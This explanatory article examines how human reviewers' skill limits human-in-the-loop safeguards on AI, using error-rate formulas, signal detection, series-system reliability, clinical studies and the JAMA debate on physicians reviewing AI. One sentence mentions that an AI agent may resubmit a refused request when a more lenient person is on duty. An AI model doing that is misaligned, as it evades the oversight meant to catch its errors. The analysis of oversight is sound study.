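# How the competence of human overseers limits human-in-the-loop safeguards

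## What a human-in-the-loop safeguard asks of the overseer

A human-in-the-loop safeguard requires a person to check an AI system's output before it takes effect, and lets them stop or correct it. For example, a radiologist confirms an AI reading of a scan, a judge considers a computed risk score before ruling on a defendant, a border officer rechecks a face that software has matched to a passport, and a programmer reads AI-written code before adding it to a product. The idea is older than present-day AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it partly to aviation, where the human operator was meant to prevent harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where a human had to authorise the consequential act.

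*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review is the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes settings, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing.

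The protection a human-in-the-loop safeguard gives depends partly on the overseer. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch an AI system and intervene when it fails; a reviewer is an overseer who checks individual outputs. Competence here means a person's measured ability to find and correct the system's errors. A job title or twenty years of practice may go along with competence, but neither measures it.

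### Approving an output and watching a system run

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a head CT scan for a patient who may be bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool marks the scan as a suspected haemorrhage, moves it up the radiologist's worklist, and supplies a probability score, a highlighted region and perhaps a draft report. The radiologist then reads the images and signs the report, changes it or ignores the tool. The tool does worse when movement blurs the images, earlier surgery has changed the anatomy or calcifications confuse the analysis. If both the tool and the radiologist miss a bleed, the patient may reach a neurosurgeon late. A false alarm can lead to treatment for a stroke the patient never had.

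The radiologist approves outputs one at a time, and no report goes out without a signature, so a radiologist who does nothing holds up the report. Other overseers watch a system that keeps acting unless they stop it, which engineers call human-on-the-loop. The usual example is the safety driver in a self-driving test car, which keeps going if the driver does nothing.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make the comparison exact with a device from computability theory, the oracle machine. This is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In their account the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave the machine with different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count. The number of real queries then sorts the arrangements:

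- With none, the human can let the machine finish or stop it, and nothing else. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring. Mathematically the machine computes a function that does not depend on the human at all.
- With exactly one, at the end, the human's answer is the output. This is endpoint action, which corresponds to a many-one reduction.
- With more than one, and perhaps no fixed limit, human and machine pass the work back and forth. This is involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

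A route planner can take any of these forms. It can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work out the departure time, road type and number of stops with the driver step by step. A radiologist who can rewrite a draft report is performing an endpoint action, but would be a trivial monitor if they could only release or block it.

The skill an overseer needs depends on the type of oversight. A person can halt a machine after recognising only that something is wrong, but Chiodo and colleagues observe that correcting its output requires someone about as capable as the machine at the original task. They favour involved interaction where possible, because each real query gives the human influence and some view of what the machine is doing. They grant, however, that long interaction causes fatigue and that many small exchanges may barely change the result.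 The mathematics also leaves out some human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice among 2<sup>20</sup> options, about a million, which is a choice nobody could make. The formalism measures how much influence a person has, without assuming that the person's answers are right.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, blur the line between approving and monitoring. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves an agent's plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step, and an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Mitchell and colleagues write that, at each request for approval, the user has to assess the decision as a task expert while keeping track of the plan, the agent's current state and everything it has already done. Many users stop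 paying close attention and click through ("approval fatigue"). They still formally approve each action, but in practice they are only loosely monitoring the system.

### Notice, judge, decide, act

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. A reviewer checking a single output must notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, decide to intervene, and carry out the intervention in time. An error gets through if any step fails, and the steps require different abilities.

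Noticing a mistake takes attention, a trained eye and a cue to notice. Gaube and colleagues ask first whether the relevant cue is available to the overseer, then whether the overseer detects it, and then whether the overseer reads it correctly. A missed bleed is harder to notice than a false alarm, because the tool highlights the region that set off a false alarm and so shows the radiologist where to look. The radiologist has to find a missed bleed without the tool's help, on an unmarked scan that may sit low in the worklist. People are also bad at staying alert through long stretches in which nothing happens.

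Judging a tool's output takes knowledge of the subject. A radiologist, for example, has to tell a calcification from fresh blood, using earlier scans and the patient's history. Knowledge of the tool also helps, since a reviewer who knows that it fails on blurred images will trust it less on those. A senior specialist may know the subject well without knowing the tool.

How much the overseer must judge depends on the system. A narrow tool produces a score for a well-defined task with measured accuracy, and the reviewer mostly has to decide whether the score makes sense in the wider context. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* contrasts this with general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis. To check an analysis properly, the reviewer must redo much of it, which removes much of the promised saving in labour. That seems right for an intelligence summary or a legal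 memo, but it is less obvious for work that is much easier to check than to do.

An overseer needs a sense of proportion and some courage to decide whether to override an AI tool. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. The clinician has noticed the disagreement and formed a view, but must still decide what to do. Accepting the flag may mean unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to take a biopsy. If the tool is correct, overriding it also means harm to the patient and legal liability for the delay. These consequences can lead a clinician to accept the flag even after judging the nodule correctly.

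An overseer can act in time only with command of the controls and enough time to use them. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing the road. According to the official investigation's timeline, as retold by Chiodo and colleagues, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, then misclassified her as another vehicle, a bicycle or "other" for the next 4.1 seconds. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

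Even a highly skilled driver could not have prevented the crash with a 0.2-second warning. But the driver had also been looking down since six seconds before impact, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, so the crash involved a failure to notice the pedestrian as well as a late warning. Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures into five categories (the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as the law) and find all five in this case. The driver bore the criminal and civil liability.

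### What skill cannot supply

Competence is only part of what makes oversight work, since a skilled person can still fail for lack of two seconds. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines an overseer as effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and what to do about it), self-control (they can choose an action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk).

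Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions. Being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so competence overlaps with several of the conditions and makes them easier to meet. Without it, they add, a person is unlikely to be effective, "if they even can be effective at all". Gaube and colleagues build on this scheme but list skill separately. In their framework, successful intervention depends on capability and feasibility. Capability includes authority, relevant skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility covers whether an intervention is available and how much time, effort and money it takes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome, but not skill.

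Overseers can have the necessary skill and still fail because they lack authority or motivation. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, whatever its members knew about statistics. Motivation can also be missing. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. When the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to apply it.

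An overseer's competence is hard to measure separately from their working conditions. Suppose a hospital finds that one radiologist lets many of the tool's errors through. The radiologist may read scans poorly, or may work the night shift with twice the caseload. A test in a quiet room would separate the two explanations, but it would probably overstate how well everyone performs at work, because it removes the usual backlog and interruptions. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has separate headings for expertise, authority, time for review and interface design. Any comparison of reviewers' competence has to hold the other conditions equal.

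### Three rates and a bias

Three numbers describe what a reviewer achieves. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. Residual error is the share of outputs that are still wrong after review.

In an invented example, an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The radiologist catches and corrects 40 of these errors, a catch rate of 80%, but wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct readings, a false override rate of 2%. The 10 remaining errors and 19 new ones make 29 wrong readings, so the residual error is 2.9%, compared with 5% without review.

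The two kinds of mistake are linked. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how an observer tells a faint signal from noise. An observer who responds to weaker evidence finds more of the signals but also raises more false alarms. Similarly, a reviewer who overrides more readily can raise the catch rate without becoming more skilled, but the false override rate rises too. Skill has improved when one rate gets better and the other does not get worse. The "override frequency" that the EDPS suggests as a performance indicator is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because it counts good and bad overrides together. The checklist pairs it with an error detection rate, which is close to the catch rate.

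Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Experiments have found it in experienced radiologists as well as in novices, so it is not the same as ignorance. A reviewer who always follows the machine never overrides a correct recommendation and never catches a wrong one, so the error rate after review is the same as the machine's. The EDPS concludes that a decision process with such a reviewer is in effect automated.

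### The least skilled overseer

Most human-in-the-loop safeguards have more than one overseer. In a radiology department, for example, people with different levels of skill share a rota. The claim to be tested is therefore that a safeguard is only as good as its least skilled overseer.

The protection a human-in-the-loop safeguard provides probably depends on the ability of the individual reviewer. The reviewer is often the last check before the output takes effect, so errors a weak reviewer misses are unlikely to be caught later. Toro-Tobon calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. That assumption is weakest for the least able clinicians. In many workflows, a single reviewer handles each output, so a patient whose scan goes to the weakest radiologist doesn't benefit from the skill of the others.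 A rule that requires "a clinician" to approve the output doesn't account for these differences in ability.

The claim also resembles the engineering idea of a weakest-link system, which fails if any one part fails and so can be no more reliable than its worst part. A single reviewer's work is somewhat like this, since a failure to notice, judge, decide or act is enough to let an error through. The comparison may not extend from the steps in one person's work to the people in a team.

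It is less clear whether this carries over. A department might have ten radiologists who read equal shares of the scans, with equally difficult cases. Nine catch 90% of the tool's errors and the tenth catches 50%. Under the claim as stated, the safeguard's catch rate is 50%, but the average over all the scans is 86%. If two people read each scan independently, as the EDPS recommends for decisions with serious consequences, the rate could be higher than either would reach alone.

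## How one reviewer's skill sets the error that gets through

A reviewer with a high catch rate can make the system's outputs less accurate, because every reviewer also changes some correct outputs. How much that matters depends on how often the system is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, a short formula gives the error rate after review.

Write *e* for the system's error rate, *h* for the reviewer's catch rate and *f* for the false override rate. A share *e* of the outputs arrive wrong, and the reviewer corrects a fraction *h* of them. (On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer is the same as giving the right one.) That leaves *e*(1 − *h*) still wrong. The other 1 − *e* of the outputs arrive right, and the reviewer turns a fraction *f* of those into errors. So:

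residual error = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds:

*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors (*h*) and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs (*f*). If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 4% of outputs stay wrong and the reviewer spoils another 1.8%, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, 0.4% stay wrong and the reviewer spoils almost 2%, so the error rate rises to about 2.4%. The reviewer's skill hasn't changed, but there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the system's own error rate is *f*/(*h* + *f*), which is about 3.2% for this reviewer.

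In the second case, even a reviewer who caught every error would leave an error rate of 1.98%, about double the system's own, if they still overrode 2% of the correct outputs. Overriding fewer correct outputs would help more. With a catch rate of 60%, the reviewer would lower the system's error rate if they overrode less than about 0.6% of the correct outputs.

Review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the example, 77% are right with the weaker system and 23% with the stronger one. A hospital that follows up its overridden readings can therefore find out whether review reduces errors, even if it doesn't know the system's error rate. These follow-ups don't reveal the errors nobody caught. The same calculation applies to a judge who departs from a computed risk score.

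Many outputs are more complicated than yes or no, so a reviewer can spot an error without correcting it. A doctor may replace one wrong diagnosis with another, and a programmer who finds a bug may fix it badly. For such outputs, *h* has to count only the errors that the reviewer corrects. Both *h* and *f* may also change as systems improve. A better system's remaining errors may be harder to see, which would lower *h*. A reviewer who learns that the system is nearly always right may override it less often, which would lower *f*. The formula describes only one reviewer. If two review the same case, the result also depends on whether they miss the same errors.

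### When one kind of error costs more

Counting errors gives a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight. If an uncaught system error does harm *C*₁ and a wrongful override does harm *C*₂, review is worth having when *e*·*h*·*C*₁ > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*C*₂. These weights can reverse both conclusions above. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed bleed does ten times the harm of a false alarm.

Suppose the tool clears 1,000 scans as free of bleeding, but ten of them show a bleed, an error rate of 1%. The same reviewer finds six of the ten and raises a false alarm on about 20 healthy patients, so wrong readings rise from 10 to 24. But with each missed bleed counted as ten false alarms, the harm falls from 100 to 60, of which 40 comes from the four bleeds still missed and 20 from the false alarms.

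Now suppose the tool flags 1,000 scans as bleeds, and 100 of those flags are wrong. The reviewer dismisses 60 of the false alarms, but also 18 of the 900 real bleeds. Wrong readings fall from 100 to 58, while the harm rises from 100 to 220. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would keep this reviewer and drop the one in the previous case, and both decisions would be mistakes. It might do better to let reviewers add alarms freely but ask them for stronger evidence before they dismiss one.

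### Ability and willingness to object

Signal detection theory describes how *h* and *f* change together when a reviewer requires stronger evidence before objecting. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. In the standard model, the impressions from wrong outputs and those from correct outputs follow bell curves of the same width, and the reviewer objects whenever an impression passes a threshold.

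The theory measures a reviewer's ability as *d*′, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The reviewer's willingness to object depends on where the threshold lies. Ability can be calculated from the two rates as *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer in the example has a *d*′ of about 2.3. The table shows the results for that same ability at three thresholds.

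| Willingness to object | Catch rate | False override rate | Residual error if the system is wrong 10% of the time | Residual error if the system is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 60% | 2% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| High | 85% | 10% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

The reviewer who objects most readily catches the most errors but does net harm with both systems. The medium threshold is nearly the best for the weaker system. For the stronger system, only the reluctant reviewer helps, and even the best threshold would lower the error rate only from 1% to about 0.88%. A more skilled reviewer, with a *d*′ of 3.5, would cut it to about 0.44% at the best threshold.

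In this model, a reviewer with any skill can avoid net harm by objecting rarely enough. Net harm therefore indicates a badly set threshold for objecting, and a negligible gain at the best threshold indicates too little skill for that system. The best threshold for the stronger system allows only one wrongful override in about 1,200 correct outputs, and real people may not be able to set a threshold that precisely.

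Automation bias acts partly like a threshold for flagging errors that is set too high. But a reviewer who trusts the machine may also stop looking closely, and having less evidence makes them less able to tell errors from correct output.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well experts could tell an AI judge's correct outputs from its wrong ones. The judge, also called EduPanel, watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without help. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the judge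 could be wrong, but did not mention the tampering.

The experts marked disagreement with planted errors 44% of the time and with correct outputs 10% of the time. They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of those four points off. They agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure does not depend on any one threshold. The 44% and 10% rates imply a *d*′ of about 1.1, less than half the invented reviewer's.

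If every flag had reversed the judge's verdict, review would have reduced errors only if the judge was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. The real judge was probably wrong less often than that, since only six of the 86 scores that the researchers left unaltered (7%) were more than a point from the reference score. At these flag rates, experts would raise a 7% error rate to about 13%. This estimate is rough, because a five-point score is not a yes-or-no answer and the judge's natural errors may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. The reference score also came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments, which may make the judge look more accurate than it was.

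The experts revised their own ratings 21% of the time when they saw a planted error and 17% of the time when they saw a correct output. A revision changed the expert's own earlier score and left the judge's score as it was, so these figures can't be read as *h* and *f*. An expert who had given a video a 4 and kept it after seeing a planted 1 had resisted the error. On a correct output, a revision could be an improvement. Dong and colleagues show that experts often disagreed with an output without changing anything, but their measures don't show how many errors would have got through if the judge's score had been the one that counted. When experts revised after seeing a planted error, 17% of the revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference.

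In most human-in-the-loop safeguards, the system's output stands unless the reviewer changes it, so the catch rate is the share of errors the reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those they correct. A reviewer who notices 44% of errors and corrects half of those has a catch rate of 22%. An endocrinologist who doubts a false cancer flag but orders the biopsy anyway has noticed the error but not caught it.

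The AI judge in the study also caught an error that the reviewers lacked the knowledge to see. A video on cell division put DNA replication in the wrong phase. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation in the first round, and one said they did not know enough biology to assess it. A reviewer in that position might well override a correct criticism. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points with the judge's help, but no comparison group rescored the videos without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

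### When the system is better than its reviewer

If a reviewer overrides the system every time they disagree with it, the final answer is always the reviewer's own, and the system's accuracy no longer matters. The outputs get better if the reviewer is more accurate than the system and worse if the reviewer is less accurate. For the two together to do better than either alone, the reviewer has to defer in some disagreements and override in others, and choose correctly most of the time.

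In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on human-AI combinations, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining the two improved results where humans alone outperformed the AI, but gave significantly worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The formula does not make this inevitable, since a weaker reviewer can still improve a stronger system by overriding it only with good reason. The averages suggest that such overrides are too rare to outweigh the mistaken ones.

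How the work is arranged also makes a difference. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it reached 76%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same written cases and scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to work as a partner. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then described where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised both.

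Seventy US physicians took part. They scored 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract but 87% according to its results section. Neither AI-assisted group differed from the AI alone by a statistically significant amount, though a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of a few points. The redesign seems to have recovered much of what physicians had been losing, without raising their scores above the AI's. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view but fell in 12. GPT-4 is now an old model, and reviewers would presumably have less room to improve on a newer one.

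### The dispute over physicians in the loop

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla, and Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual clinic company. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI working alone to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. They conclude that as AI improves, having a physician check its work will probably make care worse.

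Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes the bioethicist's argument that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician's corrections are more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. By the formula, he is right unless physicians start overriding the AI much less often. A reviewer who catches 60% of that system's errors would have to override fewer than about one in 1,700 of its correct outputs to remove more mistakes than they introduce.

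The essay gives algorithm aversion as a reason to doubt that physicians will be so sparing. This is the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to Medical Economics, the essay claims that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. If so, experts will object too readily to systems they should rarely overrule. The essay also predicts that physicians' own skills will decline as they rely on AI.

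Most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients, and the cardiologist Eric Topol has objected that the claim about real medicine remains unproven. epocrates adds that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in AI care. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and physicians and AI together still work best.

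Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the point about simulations in a reply that Wachter published on his blog in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI questioned patients through an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and made their own recommendations, which were worse than the AI's even though the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, let alone reviewed them. Comparing final recommendations also doesn't show how many overrides were right.

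Robert Wachter, a physician and one of the essay's critics, accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way when the AI has a well-prepared set of facts. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts, and points to an Oxford study in which lay people using AI diagnosed much less accurately than the AI did when it worked from written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness, and that real patients would have reported their symptoms more accurately. This disagreement matters for review because a physician who has questioned and examined the patient may have evidence that the system lacks, which would help the physician tell right outputs from wrong ones.

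The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, rejects the conclusion. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, insists that physicians have to be in the loop and says that performing a diagnostic test does not amount to practising medicine. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that he also criticises the evidence, saying that many of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments and that some do not support the thesis. The AMA had already announced a policy on its site that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In the week of the JAMA essay, it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society, in which the AMA names five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgement, human connection and the responsible use of technology.

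Whyte's point about the studies is fair. The rest of the AMA's case concerns the role of physicians, and a physician could fulfil all five responsibilities and still lower the accuracy of the diagnoses they check. To answer the essay on accuracy, the AMA would need to show that physicians' overrides in real clinics are right more often than wrong, or that the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add. Emanuel also lacks some of the figures he needs. He told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often physicians misdiagnose patients.

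## When the least skilled reviewer sets the limit

Engineers also call a weakest-link system a series system. An old string of Christmas lights is one, since the whole string goes dark when one bulb fails. If the parts fail independently of one another, the chance that the system works is the product of the chances that each part works. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) gives the formula as:

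*R*ₛ = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ

Here *R*ₛ is the reliability of the system and the other terms are the reliabilities of its *n* parts. Each reliability is at most 1, so multiplying by it can't make the product larger, and the system can't be more reliable than its least reliable part. The formula assumes that the parts fail independently, but this upper limit holds even if they tend to fail together.

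Most series systems are much less reliable than their weakest part. A machine that needs all 100 of its parts, each 99% reliable, works only 37% of the time. It would be as reliable as its weakest part only if all the other parts were perfect.

The formula came out of German work on the V-1 missile during the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, repeat a post-war report that the first ten missiles had high-quality parts but all exploded on the launch pad or fell into the English Channel. The designers reportedly first assumed that a missile would be as reliable as its weakest part. When the missiles did worse than that, the designers tried the average reliability of the parts, which was even further off. Høyland and Rausand credit the mathematician Robert Lusser with the product rule, while the Department of Defense traces it to a theory of Eric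 Pieruschka's and notes that it is sometimes called Lusser's law.

How a team of reviewers divides the work determines whether the minimum, the average or a product is the right measure, whereas only the product was right for a missile.

### Weak links and shared effort

Economists have a similar idea for public goods, which benefit a whole group no matter who provides them. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of each person's contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. This tends to happen when each person can limit the total, as when each maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets as much as its largest contributor provides, because one success is enough for everyone.

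Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' combined work. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only that stretch matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

There are also cases in between. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* weights each contribution according to its rank from smallest to largest. Equal weights give the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest gives the weakest-link rule. Cornes (2007) studies milder versions of Hirshleifer's two rules, called "weaker-link" and "better-shot". Many real teams probably fall in this middle range, where a weak member counts for more than their share of the work but doesn't determine the result alone.

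These models concern effort rather than the skill of overseers, but the two are connected, since a reviewer who needs an hour to find what a colleague finds in ten minutes has less reason to look. In Varian's model, each person weighs their own benefit from a working system against the burden of their effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by trying harder than the least diligent person, so reliability depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to burden. When everyone's efforts are added together, reliability depends on whoever has the highest ratio, and everyone else free rides by leaving the work to that person.

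Varian concludes that when some people find effort harder than others, adding people makes a system more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very easy and someone who finds it very hard. If everyone is identical, adding people leaves the outcome in his weakest-link model unchanged. Under the product rule, however, adding any imperfect part to a series lowers the reliability of the series, even if the part is as good as the rest.

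The weakest-link rule at least discourages free riding, because each person knows nobody else can make up for their lapse. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under each rule. As the theory predicted, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. A reviewer who knows a colleague will also check the output is closer to the best-shot case.

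### One team under different rules

Suppose a team has ten reviewers. Nine of them catch 90% of the system's errors, and the tenth catches 40%. Each of the ten refuses 2% of the correct outputs. Suppose also that their judgements are independent, although real reviewers often miss the same cases, which makes a second check less useful than it appears here. The system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

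When each case goes to one reviewer chosen at random, the weakest of the ten reviewers gets about ten of the 100 errors and misses six. The other nine get the remaining 90 and miss nine in total. The team misses 15 errors, and one person with a tenth of the work accounts for 40% of them. But the team still catches 85% of the errors, more than double the weakest reviewer's rate. Shared radiology worklists work this way, as do pools of caseworkers who each take the next file.

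The result is an average weighted by how many errors each reviewer sees, so it depends on the rota. If the tenth reviewer covers a busy night shift and sees 30% of the errors, the team misses 25 errors instead of 15.

When two reviewers must both approve, an error gets through only if both miss it, so their miss rates multiply. Two strong reviewers together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A strong reviewer and the weak one miss 10% of 60%, or 6%. The weak reviewer is in a fifth of the possible pairs, so on average 2% of errors get through. Some software teams require two approvals before new code goes into a product. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

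For catching errors, the two reviewers form what engineers call a parallel system, which, unlike a series system, fails only if all its parts fail. The pair with the weak reviewer catches 94% of errors, more than the strong reviewer would alone. A second reviewer with any ability to spot errors raises the catch rate, as long as the first works as hard as before.

That condition may not hold. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable, because each person leaves the work to the others. The effect would have to be large here, since two reviewers who each catch 85% of errors alone would have to slip to about 61% each before the pair did worse than one of them working alone. They could slip that far if each assumed the other had read the file properly, and the record would still show two approvals.

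**One reviewer, with a second try after a refusal.** If a reviewer refuses an output, the person who submitted it can send it unchanged to another reviewer, who doesn't know about the refusal. An error gets through if either reviewer approves it, so the more lenient one decides the outcome. Two strong reviewers both catch an error 81% of the time, and a strong and a weak reviewer both catch it 36% of the time. The average over all possible pairs is 72%, so 28% of errors get through.

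Few organisations would choose to let their least skilled reviewer set the limit, but many probably allow it by accident. If one colleague rejects a programmer's code, the programmer may ask a more agreeable one. Someone travelling on another person's passport may be turned away at one desk and try another. An AI agent may repeat a refused request later, when someone else is on duty.

With no limit on tries, all ten reviewers have to catch an error to stop it, and about 85% of errors get through. The catch rate of 15% is well below the weakest reviewer's 40%, so the weakest-link claim is too optimistic in this case. Replacing the tenth reviewer with another strong one would only reduce the share of errors that get through to 65%. If the submitter knows which reviewer is lenient and can go straight to them, 60% of errors get through on the first try.

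**A separate reviewer for each site.** Ten hospitals of equal size might have one reviewer each. If nine of the reviewers miss 10% of errors and the tenth misses 60%, the average is 15%, the same as under random assignment. But the reviewer at the tenth hospital still catches only 40% of the errors affecting patients there. Small courts with one judge and remote border posts can have the same problem.

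The table compares these arrangements and adds a committee of three that decides by majority vote. The fourth column shows how many errors would get through if the tenth reviewer were as good as the others.

| Arrangement | What decides the result | Errors let through, per 100 | The same, if all ten caught 90% | Correct outputs refused, per 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer at random | Average | 15 | 10 | 18 |
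| Two must approve | Product of the miss rates | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Second try after a refusal | More lenient reviewer | 28 | 19 | Fewer than 1 |
| Majority of three | Agreement of any two | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Own reviewer, at the weak site | Minimum | 60 | 10 | 18 |

### The price of a stricter rule

The last column shows why an organisation might not require two approvals for everything. Each reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of correct outputs, and a correct output has to get past both. The rule is parallel for stopping errors, since either reviewer can stop one, but in series for letting correct outputs through.

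Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same problem in firms and whole economies, where people sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at each level, with what they called polyarchies, in which any of several decision-makers can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. Requiring two approvals creates a small hierarchy, and allowing a second try creates a small polyarchy.

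If every mistake counts equally, the second try does best, because correct outputs outnumber errors nine to one. It leads to about 28 mistakes per 1,000 outputs, compared with 33 for a single reviewer and 38 for two approvals. But if letting an error through does ten times as much harm as refusing a correct output, the second try does the most harm, and two approvals do about a third as much harm as a single reviewer. Two approvals do less harm than a single reviewer whenever letting an error through is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as refusing a correct output.

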